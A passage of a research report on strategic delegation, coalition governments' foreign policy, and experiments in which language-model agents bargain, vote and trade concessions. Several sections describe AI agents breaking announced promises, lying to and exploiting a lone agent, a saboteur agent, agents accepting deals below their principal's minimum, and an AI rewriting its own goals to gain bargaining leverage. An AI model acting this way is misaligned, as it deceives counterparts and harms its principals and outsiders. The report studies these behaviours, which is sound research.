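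In *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, Harstad (2008) shows how the voting rule affects the choice of delegate. In his model, districts decide whether to carry out a joint project and can pay one another. Under unanimity, a district can gain by sending a reluctant delegate. Suppose two districts each value a project at 10, but one sends a delegate who values it at only 4. The delegates see a total gain of 14 and split it equally, so the reluctant delegate receives a payment of 3 on top of the project. Its district ends up with 13 and the other with 7. If both districts choose delegates who see no value in the project, they lose a project worth 20 to them in total.

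When a smaller majority is enough, whoever forms it will look for members who need little persuading. A district with a reluctant delegate therefore risks being left out and taxed by the majority. Districts then send enthusiasts, who may approve projects that cost more than they are worth. In Harstad's model, unanimity would select the right projects if districts did not delegate strategically. Because they do, it selects too few, and the best rule requires less than unanimity. He suggests this may help explain why observers see the EU's Council of Ministers, which needs unanimity or large majorities, as more attached to the status quo than the European Parliament.

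In politics, the available candidates and the drawbacks of electing an odd one limit strategic delegation. Harstad notes that such delegation is less attractive when the same representative also makes decisions at home. A principal with an AI agent can instead write separate goals for each negotiation. However, an extreme delegate changes the other side's offers only if the other side can tell what the delegate will refuse. A principal may tell its agent to bluff, and an opponent who suspects this has little reason to give way.

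### Changing one's own preferences for leverage

A bargainer without a delegate could try to become tougher itself. The mildest way is to commit to rejecting low offers, which doesn't change what the bargainer wants. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models bargainers who announce that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a threshold they choose, with some chance that the announcement binds them when they vote.

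An AI system might even be able to improve its bargaining position by changing what it wants. This worry came up in an online discussion of Ngo's coalitional theory of agency, where one participant described a way for two AI systems to merge without trusting each other's descriptions of themselves. Both would watch as one of them was rebuilt from source code that they had inspected, and the old version would then hand over its resources and shut down. Ngo replied that this proves only what the new version wants. For example, a system could demand more cake by falsely claiming that it gets very angry without it, then use the rebuilding to become a system that really does get angry and can prove it.

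The participant answered that the two sides should bargain over each system's original goals, which they might reconstruct from records of its training. Ngo doubted that this would work between systems of similar intelligence, because one side's ability to deceive would grow with the other's ability to detect deception. Earlier behaviour may not be enough to identify a system's goals either, since an observer can't easily tell a sincere change of goals from better deception.

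A system that remade itself this way would also face a drawback that a district with a tough delegate does not. The district keeps its original goals and can judge the deal by them, while the rebuilt system has to live with its anger and really will be worse off if the talks fail. Anger also helps only if it makes the system more willing to walk away. A system that merely came to want cake more, and would take any slice over none, would be easier to exploit, like the delegate who wanted 20 and accepted 0.

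The same participant also worried about the opposite pressure. Systems with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to merge, so others might simplify their goals to join a winning coalition or defend themselves against one. Similarly, Harstad's districts send enthusiasts when they fear being left out of the majority. Ngo answered that few agents would want their goals greatly simplified, which gives them a shared reason to limit this competition. However, Besley and Coate's districts also share a reason to stop sending enthusiasts, but neither gains by stopping alone.

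## Do coalition governments act more extremely than single-party governments?

Vetoes could make a coalition government cautious, or they could let a small partner push the larger ones towards policies they dislike. Researchers have tested both predictions on foreign policy, which the cabinet mostly decides in parliamentary democracies.

The first studies of whether coalitions are more warlike than single-party governments had conflicting results. Some found that coalitions were more likely to get into international disputes or to retaliate in them, while others found no difference. Kaarbo and Beasley (2008), in *Taking It to the Extreme*, argued that nobody can predict the direction of a coalition's policy without knowing what its parties want. A small party may be more peaceful than its partners, as the German Greens were over Iraq in 2002. If small parties pull some governments towards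 conflict and others towards cooperation, coalitions could look average overall and still take more drastic steps than single-party governments do, an idea scholars now call the extremity hypothesis.

### Scoring foreign policy from −10 to +10

To test the hypothesis, Kaarbo and Beasley used a catalogue of newsworthy acts by governments, from public comments to military clashes. Their sample contained 26,844 events from 21 parliamentary democracies between 1966 and 1989. A scale by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein scores each type of event from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). Kaarbo and Beasley defined extremity as the absolute value of this score, so −6 and +6 both count as 6. A government with one act at each of those scores would average 0 on Goldstein's scale and 6 for extremity. They also recorded whether each act was only verbal, like a threat or a promise, or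 committed resources, like a grant of aid or the use of force.

In the raw data, coalitions were more hostile and more extreme than single-party governments. But Israel and West Germany supplied 82% of the coalition events, and Israel's actions were more hostile than any other country's in the sample. Comparing the raw events would largely have meant comparing Israel with everyone else, so Kaarbo and Beasley weighted them to make every country count equally. The average country had about 1,280 events, so each of Israel's 9,320 counted for about a seventh of an event, and each of Luxembourg's 40 counted for 32. After weighting, the difference in hostility disappeared, but coalitions still scored 0.21 higher on extremity. They also remained more extreme when Kaarbo and Beasley left out Israel, West Germany and the United Kingdom.

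Weighting does not solve another problem, which is that hundreds of acts by the same government are not independent pieces of evidence. In their most demanding test, Kaarbo and Beasley therefore gave each government a single average score and compared 216 governments (217 in the paper's tables). These are the differences after adjusting for national power:

| Measure | Coalitions minus single-party governments | p-value |
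|---|---|---|
| Direction (−10 to 10) | −0.215 | .283 |
| Extremity (0 to 10) | 0.245 | .029 |
| Share of acts that committed resources | 0.012 | .475 |

A p-value of .029 means that if the type of government made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time. The gap in extremity is probably not due to chance, but it is small. On Goldstein's scale, an optimistic comment scores 0.1 and a proposal 0.8, so the gap of a quarter of a point is about a third of the difference between them.

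The type of government may not be the cause, either. In this test, 11 of the 21 countries had only one kind of government throughout. Israel, Belgium and the Netherlands always had coalitions, while Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom never did. Much of the comparison is therefore between countries, which also differ in other ways, such as how dangerous their neighbours are.

### What a high score means

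In this report's terms, Goldstein's scale measures high-magnitude action, regardless of what the governing parties wanted. If three parties all want to send troops abroad and do so, the event gets a high extremity score, even though each party got exactly what it wanted. If one party wants to send troops, another wants to send a large aid package, and they settle on a statement of concern, the score is close to zero, even though neither wanted only a statement.

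Researchers would need to know the outcome each party most wanted on each decision to test whether coalitions make their members worse off, go beyond what any member wanted, or follow the member furthest from the rest. Even a large and certain difference in extremity between coalition and single-party governments would not show any of these things.

### Four explanations and how they fared

Beasley and Kaarbo used the same catalogue again in 2014 to ask why coalitions might be more extreme, and considered four explanations. A small party might capture the government by threatening to leave. A government with shaky support at home might act dramatically abroad to look capable or distract voters. Parties might take more risks when voters can't tell which of them to blame. Or the parties might logroll, as in Snyder's account of imperial overexpansion.

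The main tests compared coalitions only with other coalitions, using 12,257 events from coalitions of two to five parties. Beasley and Kaarbo left out larger coalitions because nearly all the events involving them came from Israel.

| Explanation | What they measured | Prediction | Result among coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by a small party | Whether a junior party was critical to the coalition | More extreme with a critical party | Less extreme, by 0.40 |
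| Weakness at home | The coalition's share of seats in parliament | More extreme with fewer seats | More extreme, by 0.10 for every ten percentage points |
| Diffused accountability | Number of parties | More extreme with more parties | No clear effect (0.004 per party) |
| Logrolling | Number of parties | More extreme with more parties | No clear effect (0.004 per party) |

A junior party was critical if its departure would cost the coalition its majority, or if the coalition already lacked one. Coalitions with such a party were also more cooperative and committed resources less often, so the party seems to have restrained the government. This is evidence against capture, but Beasley and Kaarbo did not code the parties' ideology, so a party that could bring down the government counted as a potential hijacker even if it was the most moderate member. The comparison group was also unusual,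 because a coalition without a critical junior party can lose any junior partner and keep its majority. The result could therefore mean that these secure coalitions are unusually bold.

The evidence that weakness at home makes coalitions more extreme is mixed. Coalitions with fewer seats were more extreme and more hostile, as this explanation predicts, but they committed resources less often, and minority coalitions were no more extreme than majority coalitions. Single-party governments, by contrast, were more extreme when they had more seats. Beasley and Kaarbo suggest that a weak single-party government lacks the confidence to take risks, while a weak coalition is doubly vulnerable and tries to distract people from domestic troubles. They had no data on those troubles, and they describe this account as speculation.

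### Do more parties mean more extremity?

Beasley and Kaarbo write in the study's abstract that "more parties and weak parliaments promote extremity in coalitions", which gives a different impression from these results. When they compared coalitions with one another, the estimated effect of an extra party on extremity was close to zero (0.004, with a standard error of 0.023). An extra party was associated with more hostility, however, with a direction score 0.14 lower.

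The abstract's claim seems to come from a later model, which pools all 23,438 events from coalitions and single-party governments. In this model, each extra party adds a statistically significant 0.049 to extremity. However, because single-party governments are included as governments with one party, the number of parties correlates too strongly with whether a government is a coalition (0.8) for Beasley and Kaarbo to put both into the same model. The effect of an extra party may largely repeat the earlier finding that coalitions as a whole are more extreme.

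The average scores show the same pattern. Governments of three or four parties were the most extreme, those of five were the most moderate, and two-party coalitions were about as extreme as single-party governments. The abstract's claim therefore holds for governments in general but not among coalitions. Commitment also had no clear link to the number of parties among coalitions, so the paper's conclusion overstates that result too.

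The original finding is also weaker in the pooled models. Once Beasley and Kaarbo controlled for each government's share of seats and whether it had a majority, coalitions scored 0.10 higher than single-party governments, about half the weighted difference from 2008.

Even if adding parties to a coalition made it act much more extremely, that would not show whether diffused accountability or logrolling was the cause, since both predict this effect. Beasley and Kaarbo acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two, which call for different remedies. If parties take risks because nobody can blame them, a ban on trades would not restrain them, but a public record of who supported what might. A principal could keep such a record of the components in a composite system.

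### European coalitions after the Cold War

The most recent large test did not replicate the finding that coalitions act more extremely. In *Governing Abroad*, Oktay (2022) analysed 11,211 foreign-policy events from 30 European countries between 1994 and 2004. She used Goldstein's scale in much the same way, treating scores far from zero in either direction as intense commitments. In a simple model, coalitions scored 0.064 lower than single-party governments, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a model that allowed for similarities between events from the same country, they scored 0.145 lower, and the difference was significant.

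Oktay says the earlier conclusion no longer holds once researchers control for whether a government has a majority. This can't be the whole explanation, because Beasley and Kaarbo's pooled model also included that control and still found coalitions more extreme. Her sample, unlike theirs, starts after the Cold War and leaves out Israel, Japan, India and Canada. Whatever the reason, a small effect that changed sign in a different set of countries is weak evidence of a general tendency.

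Oktay's explanation is that coalitions differ too much to have a common tendency. She divides them into three types. Minority coalitions lack a majority in parliament. Minimum-winning coalitions would lose their majority if any partner left. Oversized coalitions could lose at least one partner and keep their majority. She also measures how far apart the partners are, using the standard deviation of their positions on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. For example, the partners in the Dutch coalition of 2003 stood at 4.6, 6.1 and 7.4, a standard deviation of 1.4.

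Minority coalitions made less intense commitments than single-party majority governments, scoring 0.275 lower. Neither of the other types differed significantly until Oktay took the spread into account, and then oversized coalitions scored 0.323 higher. In a further model, she allowed the spread to matter more in oversized coalitions than elsewhere. Its estimates imply the following gap between an oversized coalition and a single-party majority government:

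gap = 0.551 − 0.402 × spread

The gap falls to zero at a spread of about 1.4, so oversized coalitions act more forcefully than a single party only when their members largely agree. Members who agree have little need to trade, which makes logrolling an unlikely cause. Oktay attributes the extra boldness to shared blame. She thinks parties in such coalitions may even go against their own voters' wishes if they expect to be re-elected anyway, and she gives Finland's decision to join the euro as an example.

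An extra point of spread lowered the score by only 0.063 in minimum-winning coalitions, compared with 0.291 in other governments. Oktay had expected disagreement to make minimum-winning coalitions especially cautious, because any partner can deprive them of their majority. She writes at one point that divisions inside these coalitions lead to more assertive commitments, but the figures show only that divisions barely weaken commitments.

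A second test gives her more support. Minimum-winning coalitions with parties from both the left and the right scored about 0.27 higher than those with parties from only one side, but this only brought them level with single-party majority governments.

Oktay thinks logrolling explains these results. The idea is plausible because a minimum-winning coalition needs every partner's vote to keep its majority, so each partner can ask for something in return. But she turned to logrolling after her original prediction failed, and her statistical models include no measure of trades, so the direct evidence comes from her case studies.

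### What the parties traded

Dutch parties had to decide whether to support the 2003 invasion of Iraq during an early election and the coalition talks that followed. The centre-right Christian Democrats favoured support. According to Oktay, two parties to their left, Labour and the smaller D66, accepted this position in return for the prospect of cabinet seats, although each could have refused. The Netherlands gave the war political support in March and sent troops to a stabilisation force in June. D66 joined the government, but Labour's talks with the Christian Democrats broke down, so it got no cabinet seats in return for its concession.

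Denmark joined the same war under a minority coalition of Liberals and Conservatives, which needed votes from the right-wing Danish People's Party. Oktay finds that the coalition and the party backed each other's policy interests, and she considers this the main reason parliament approved the war. Other accounts give more weight to the prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who was convinced of the case for war by September 2002. One scholar she cites says Rasmussen made the decision himself after a phone call from President Bush.

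If Oktay is right about both countries, logrolling led to bolder action by giving the leading party what it already wanted. The Dutch parties that gave way had wanted their country to do less, and neither government adopted a policy more extreme than every party's ideal point. These trades are therefore poor evidence for the process Snyder described.

Trades between coalition parties look more like a way out of deadlock than a cause of extreme action. Hagan, Everts and colleagues (2001), in *Foreign Policy by Coalition*, suggest that a government can sometimes win over a strong dissenter by conceding on another issue, especially if the dissenter is a small single-issue party. This works best when the two issues are unrelated enough that the parties do not see their demands as incompatible.

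Coalitions whose members can't agree on a trade can stall for years. In December 1979, NATO proposed placing 48 missiles in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government asked for two years to decide. According to Oktay, it took six, postponing the decision three times before it agreed. Hagan and colleagues use the episode to illustrate a cabinet that needs everyone's consent. A coalition that trades will act more often than a deadlocked one, but not necessarily more than its members want.

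### When can a small party capture foreign policy?

Beasley and Kaarbo describe one study that did account for ideology, in which Joe Clare (2010) measured how far a left-wing or right-wing outlier party stood from the rest of its coalition. Governments were more likely to start international disputes if the outlier was on the right than if it was on the far left. This is the best statistical evidence that outliers pull governments towards their own side, though it does not show how close the final policy came to what the outlier wanted.

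Clare's result also helps explain why Beasley and Kaarbo found no sign of capture. A far-left party that keeps its country out of a dispute may have got what it wanted, but it has prevented a hostile act that would have scored high on extremity. Its success would therefore count as evidence against capture in their test.

Clare argues that larger parties take an extreme party's threats seriously because its voters would punish it for backing down. Italian politics provides three counterexamples. Coticchia and Davidson's *The Limits of Radical Parties in Coalition Foreign Policy* examines the centre-left governments that debated military operations in Albania in 1997, Kosovo in 1999 and Afghanistan from 2006 to 2008. Each government depended on radical left-wing parties that opposed the use of force, but went ahead anyway. These were the only such cases in Italy after the Cold War, so Coticchia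 and Davidson did not pick them from a larger set, but all three come from one country.

The Albanian case shows that a party can have the power to bring down a government and not use it. The Communist Refoundation party, whose votes kept Romano Prodi's government in office, voted against sending troops. Prodi got the mission through parliament with opposition votes, and two days later the party supported him in a vote of confidence. Its leader said, "No to the mission, no to the crisis of the government."

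Coticchia and Davidson offer three reasons for such restraint:

1. Radical parties feared the blame for bringing the right to power. The Northern League had brought down a right-wing government in 1994, and Communist Refoundation did not want to become known as the left's version of it.
2. They cared more about other issues. Communist Refoundation's 1996 programme left foreign and defence policy to the last of its ten chapters. The party did bring Prodi down in 1998, but over the budget.
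3. They could satisfy their voters in cheaper ways, such as joining protests or changing how the army carried out a mission. In Albania, they obtained a deadline for withdrawal and a larger role for aid organisations.

Communist Refoundation's decline after 1998 suggests that its fear of blame was reasonable. Its share of the vote fell from 8.57% in 1996 to 4.2% in the 1999 European elections. Some of the lost votes probably went to the Party of Italian Communists, a breakaway group that had opposed bringing Prodi down and won 2%.

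During the Kosovo war, that breakaway party was itself in government and kept loosening its limits. It first opposed letting NATO use Italian bases for an attack. When the government allowed this, the party threatened to withdraw its ministers if Italian forces took part. Italian aircraft then joined the campaign, and one of the party's politicians declared a ground invasion the line the government must not cross. Such threats stop working once the larger parties learn that they can ignore them without consequence.

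Coticchia and Davidson treat the radicals' pacifism as extreme and the governments' decisions as moderate, because it would have been extraordinary for Italy to refuse to join its allies. Goldstein's scale would rank them in the opposite order, with air strikes near the hostile end and a refusal much closer to the middle. If the radicals had won, the outcome would clearly have been led by outliers, but Italy's extremity score would have been lower.

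Small parties also failed to stop policy changes in Japan and Turkey. Kaarbo (2017), in *Coalition Politics, International Norms, and Foreign Policy*, examines two disputes in which junior partners threatened the government's survival. In 1993, Japan's new seven-party coalition disagreed about whether to keep the country's ban on imported rice. Most Japanese politicians had vowed not to let in a single grain, but the government opened the market under pressure from its trading partners. Between 1999 and 2002, a Turkish coalition was divided over whether to abolish the death penalty, which conflicted with the EU's human rights norms. The coalition eventually agreed to abolish it despite internal objections.

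These two cases are among twelve from the Netherlands, Japan and Turkey in Kaarbo's earlier book, *Coalition Politics and Cabinet Decision Making*. The rice and death-penalty decisions do not fit the popular images of Japanese cabinets as paralysed by conflict and Turkish ones as hijacked by extremists. According to Coticchia and Davidson's summary of the book, the outcome of a dispute depended mainly on how united each party was, whether the issue could be divided, who had the authority to decide and what each party stood to gain politically. The Japanese and Turkish cases show that a determined junior partner can lose, but not how often, because Kaarbo does not present them as a representative sample.

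Capture may depend on who runs the foreign ministry. Oppermann, Brummer and van Willigen (2016), in *Coalition Governance and Foreign Policy Decision Making*, combine this with the question of how freely the minister can act, and predict four results:

| Who holds the foreign ministry | The minister has a free hand | Partners can check the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Largest party | Much like a single-party government | More moderate policy |
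| Junior party | Capture by the junior party | Deadlock |

Oppermann and colleagues base these predictions on experience in Western Europe and support them with examples rather than a statistical test. In Britain's coalition of 2010 to 2015, the Liberal Democrats held no foreign-policy ministry but had several ways to restrain the Conservatives, which they used to block more extreme choices on Europe and nuclear weapons. In Germany, the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, held the foreign ministry from 2009 to 2013. They got the government to call for the United States to withdraw its nuclear weapons from Germany and to abstain in the 2011 UN Security Council vote on Libya.

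The contrast fits the theory of agenda control. But the German party used its control of the ministry to keep Germany out of a military operation, and a study that counted only dramatic acts would have missed that influence.

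## What happens when language-model agents with opposed goals bargain?

Researchers can set each language-model agent's goals, run a game, then change one rule and run the same game again. This is close to rerunning a coalition's foreign policy with a different party in charge of the foreign ministry, which nobody can do with a real coalition.

In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), four AI buyers and four AI sellers traded under different market rules. Changing only the rules affected the results about as much as switching to a different family of models. When buyers and sellers bargained in pairs, prices came close to competitive levels, but many worthwhile trades never happened.

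### Majority rule and unanimity

Ali compared voting rules among three representatives with opposed goals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played all three, in separate calls. One representative made an opening offer from a menu of eight plans, the other two made counteroffers, and the first then made a final offer, which all three voted on.

The groups' interests conflicted in 12 of the 18 games, and each of those menus contained exactly one plan that was better than the fallback for everyone. Ali played each game to a final vote twice under each rule, once showing the representatives only which plans the others had nominated and once adding the messages that went with them. These are the results of the conflict games:

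| Result of the final vote | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| A plan passed at one group's expense | 15 | 0 |
| A plan passed that benefited everyone | 0 | 2 |
| The groups got their fallbacks | 9 | 22 |

The veto protected the groups. If Ali had required three yes votes in the majority-rule games, all 15 harmful deals would have failed with the same offers and votes. But the veto seldom led to anything better. Under unanimity, the other two representatives never nominated the plan that would have helped everyone, and the proposer put it to a vote only twice. In the six games without a conflict, the representatives always passed the plan that was best for all of them.

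The 22 failures were jointly worse outcomes, because every group would have preferred another available plan. They weren't extreme in any other sense.

### The plan that never reached a vote

Ali then built a simpler game to see where in the bargaining compromises were lost, this time using Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model. The menu of plans P, Q and R earlier in this reference comes from one of these games. Representative 1 chose the only plan to be offered, which needed all three votes to pass.

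Representative 2 publicly asked for plan P, which would have raised the groups' payoffs from 41, 42 and 42 to 51, 58 and 60. Representative 1 then offered plan Q instead, which would have paid 77, 33 and 71. Representative 2 voted no, the other two voted yes, and everyone got the fallback.

Representative 1 served its own group badly. Plan R would have given that group 57 points and still left the others better off than the fallback, so it was the best offer the others had reason to accept. Representative 1 tried for 77 and ended up with 41 as a result. Representative 2 looks like the obstacle in the voting record, although it had asked for a plan that would have helped everyone.

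Ali tested whether proposers would choose better if they were shown how many groups gained under each plan. In each of 60 new games, two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three votes, but only one received the counts. The representatives agreed on a plan that helped everyone in 31 games when the proposer had the counts and in 6 when it did not. In an earlier set of 60 games, this number rose from 1 to 37 with the counts, but the copy with the counts was also the only one to get the reminder.

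Across both versions of the 60 games, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83. However, Ali had screened models for the ability to vote this way and dropped a smaller one that got 2 of 24 test decisions wrong.

Even 31 out of 60 is no better than chance. Two of the four options on each menu helped everyone, so a proposer picking at random would have offered one of them about half the time. Putting representative 2's request to the vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games. The counts seem to have made proposers less likely to choose their favourite plan, but a proposer could have used them by choosing any plan marked "3", without thinking about how the others would vote.

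Similar help could do harm under majority rule. In a side study with GPT-4.1, Ali gave proposers the counts and told them to assume that groups vote for plans that benefit them. This made proposers 32 percentage points more likely to pick the plan with the highest payoff for themselves among those with enough supporters. Under unanimity, they proposed the compromise in nine of the 12 conflict games, up from one. Under majority rule, two supporters are enough, so the same skill helps a proposer find the deal that benefits it most at the third group's expense. Ali did not put these offers to a vote, so the size of this risk is unknown.

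All of these games had short menus, a single final offer and the same model in every role. They also left no room for trades across issues, which could have changed the outcome. Plan Q had the highest total of any plan, 181 points compared with 169 for plan P. If representatives 1 and 3 could have given up 17 and 9 points to representative 2, perhaps by conceding on another issue, the groups would have received 60, 59 and 62 points, and all three would have been better off than under plan P.

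### Agents that learned to logroll

Agents can make such trades when they have several things to divide. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, in six negotiation games. After each batch of 400 conversations, they trained a second model to predict how well a negotiation would end given the agent's next message. They then trained the agent to write messages that the second model predicted would lead to good outcomes. The agent's reward depended only on the final deal and how quickly the agent reached it, and nobody taught it a strategy.

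In one game, Deal or No Deal, two agents divide a pool of items without seeing each other's values. One pool looked like this:

| Item | Number | Value of each to the trained agent | Value of each to its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hat | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Ball | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the agents could split every pile in half, each would get 5 points. Before training, they quickly identified a trade of the books for the hat, but they kept recalculating their scores, mixed up their shares, and stopped after 11 turns without a deal. After four rounds of training, the agent asked what its partner wanted and proposed keeping the books and one ball. The partner accepted. The exchange took four turns and gave each agent 8 points, for the highest possible combined score.

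On new item pools, the trained agent's average return rose from 0.52 to 0.70, where 1 would mean getting 5 points immediately. Much of the gain came from closing deals faster. The untrained model already traded across item types in 72% of conversations, and training raised this only to 80%. The trained agent revealed its own item values less often (57% of conversations, down from 71%) and used what its partner had revealed more often (91%, up from 83%). These percentages rely on another language model's coding of the conversations.

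Deal or No Deal has a fixed pool and no third party, so the trades could not hurt anyone outside the game. The finding still matters for composite systems because it shows that rewarding an agent for its own results can unintentionally strengthen logrolling. A designer who gives each component its own score might strengthen it in the same way.

### Five parties and a saboteur

A package deal lets agents trade concessions without making separate promises. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate projects with five issues, such as budget, location and compensation. Each issue had four options, so there were 1,024 possible packages. The agents took turns proposing a package, which passed if at least four of them, including the proposer, supported it. Each agent had private scores for the options and a private minimum it was supposed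 to insist on. One agent had a secret goal of making the talks fail.

The same five agents played 20 games in a row, and after each game they could rate how much they trusted one another. In the main version, which had two hard bargainers, 82.5% to 100% of assessments gave the saboteur the lowest trust score by the fifth game.

When agents saw their trust scores but got no advice on using them, 47% to 64.5% of games ended without a deal, which was not significantly better than with no scores. Yet every game had a package that met the minimum of all four honest agents, who had enough votes to pass it.

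The next table shows how often agents reached a deal when only one of the honest agents was a hard bargainer. The ranges cover three methods of rating trust.

| What the agents received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Trust scores | 43.0–48.5% | 35.5–45.0% |
| Trust scores and advice on using them | 42.5–52.5% | 58.0–68.5% |

The advice needed accurate scores to work. When Sarker and colleagues gave agents the same advice with random scores, agreement did not change significantly.

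The saboteur could not block a package alone, but it could if any honest agent also held out for a better deal. In the version with two hard bargainers and no trust scores, those bargainers voted against 72% of acceptable packages with Gemini and 81% with Grok. Some reasoned that it was too early to settle. Others wrongly assumed that the saboteur's opposition had already doomed the package, so their own vote made no difference.

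But a high agreement rate can include many bad deals. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of games without trust scores, but about 68% of those deals gave some agent less than its minimum. With reasoning on, it reached a deal in 95.5% of games, and that share fell to about 15%. An agent that accepts less than its minimum could also agree to a logroll that its principal would want it to refuse.

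### Do agents keep their promises?

If the issues come up one at a time, agents have to rely on promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested how well promises hold in a two-player board game. Each move uses up a chip that matches the square's colour. Both players start with two green chips, and the rest of their chips are red for one player and blue for the other. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. The players can promise to supply the chips for each other's later moves, but they can break those promises.

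Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. On average, players failed to keep 32% of their promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let players negotiate a contract before the game. The most successful kind listed who would pay for which squares, and the game enforced it. The players' combined score rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%. On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the dependent player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

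The stronger player could have demanded more for its help but usually didn't. About half of the contracts on these uneven boards had each player cover the same number of squares. Agents demanded more when the contracts transferred points instead. On 39% of the boards, only one player stood to receive any points from the other.

Contracts in ordinary language sometimes made the agents less successful. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with such a contract, compared with 61% without one and 79% with the enforced list. The agents often cited the contract as a reason to refuse further trades they still needed.

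How often a model does what it announced also depends on the game. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents planned privately, announced what they would do and then acted. When all five were copies of GPT-5.2, they broke 97% of their announcements in one game and 15% in another. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate ranged from 0% to 62% across games. In the games where agents broke the most announcements, they had already planned more than 90% of the breaks privately.

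A designer therefore can't infer from a model's behavior in one task that it will keep its side of a vote trade in another. Enforcing trades would solve this problem, but it would also hold agents to trades that harm others.

### Majorities that exploit a minority

One of the games that Shi and colleagues used was the diner's dilemma. Five agents each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. An expensive meal is the better choice for each agent whatever the others order. But if all five order cheaply, each gets 3 points, and if all five order expensively, each gets only 2. The agents played ten rounds, in groups where one agent ran on a different model from the other four:

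| Lone agent | The other four | Lone agent's average payoff | Average payoff of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered expensive ones. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Llama, the only agent of its kind in these games, announced its choice first. It did even worse when it announced last, with payoffs of 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents, apparently because it heard and believed more false announcements.

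Each of the four agents in the majority chose the option with the highest payoff for itself, which was enough to exploit Llama without a deal among them. The lone Claude agent avoided the loss by doing the same. The effect also depends on the game. The gap was at most 0.45 points in a game about contributing to a shared pool and below 0.40 in three others.

A simulation in *LLM Economist* (2025) comes closer to a logroll. Its agents elect a planner each year by majority vote, and the planner sets taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other while the third ended up about 25% worse off. The two may have been trading support, or they may have wanted similar taxes. In another simulation from the same paper, changes of planner improved welfare, so the example shows that such a majority can form but not how often.

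### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether AI agents trade votes across issues. The closest is *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), in which agents proposed rules about AI governance and then voted for one of them. Agents returned a vote they had received in the previous round 16% of the time in groups of ten different models, and 45% of the time in groups of five copies of one model.

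Group size explains part of this difference, since an agent voting at random would return a vote about 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five. The agents also had little reason to trade. A winning rule earned its author 10 points, and a tie earned everyone 5. Two agents who took turns supporting each other would average 5 points a round, the same as if everyone voted for themselves. The agents also had no private stake in what the rules said.

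In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) trained agents on the manifestos of Flemish parties and had them negotiate a coalition agreement covering 22 policy topics. They apply the label "logrolling" to any clause that combines competing manifesto passages into something new, but such a clause could be an ordinary compromise on one topic. The design also discouraged agents from giving up core promises, though a party might do so in a real logroll.

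Other studies cover only parts of the test. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies which agents team up based on their skills, but not what a coalition decides. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that a trade between two players changes what a third can get later, but the third player can also trade, while someone outside the group cannot.

A direct test could give three agents two bills each, as in the example of Ada, Ben and Cleo. Each agent would know only its own gains and losses, so it would have to find out who cared about what, and it could lie about its own priorities. The group would vote on each bill separately. Researchers could compare agents that can't communicate, agents that can make promises and break them, and agents that can sign over their votes. They could also vary the payoffs:

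| Sponsor's gain from a bill | Loss to each other member | Prediction if agents trade for their own gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Every swap pays, but passing all six bills leaves each agent 2 points down |
| 5 | 2 | Every swap pays, and passing all six leaves each agent 2 points up |
| 2 | 3 | No swap pays, so no bills pass |

The last row checks for a simpler explanation. Van Mulders and colleagues warn that standard training makes models agreeable. If agents passed one another's bills even when the swaps lost them points, agreeableness would explain this better than logrolling would.

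The experiment also needs an outsider who has no vote but loses when bills pass, such as a principal who loses 3 points per bill. With the payoffs in the middle row, if all six bills passed, the agents would gain 6 points in total and the principal would lose 18. Researchers could tell only some groups of agents about this loss, to see whether knowing about it makes them hold back. Testing whether trades push policy beyond what any agent wanted would require letting the agents set budgets of any size instead of voting yes or no.

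Researchers already have many of the tools to study this question. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a generator for games in which the parties make binding commitments one step at a time. Trades would also be easier to study among agents than in parliaments, because legislators, as Guerrero and Matter note, try to keep their trades secret, whereas an experimenter can read every message the agents send.

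Researchers could rerun Casella and Palfrey's experiment with agents and compare the results with those of the original student participants. In other multi-player bargaining games, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found that language models and 216 people achieved similar total gains, though the models traded more cautiously. Many of the experiments so far used small models or models from 2025, so a new test should include the strongest current models. These may be better at finding trades that benefit the traders, including trades that leave others worse off.

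## Can a group of AI agents become more extreme without trading?

If researchers ran the missing experiment and the agents reached an outcome that none of them had wanted, vote trading would be only one possible explanation. Psychologists have studied some of the others for more than fifty years.

### Other routes to an extreme decision

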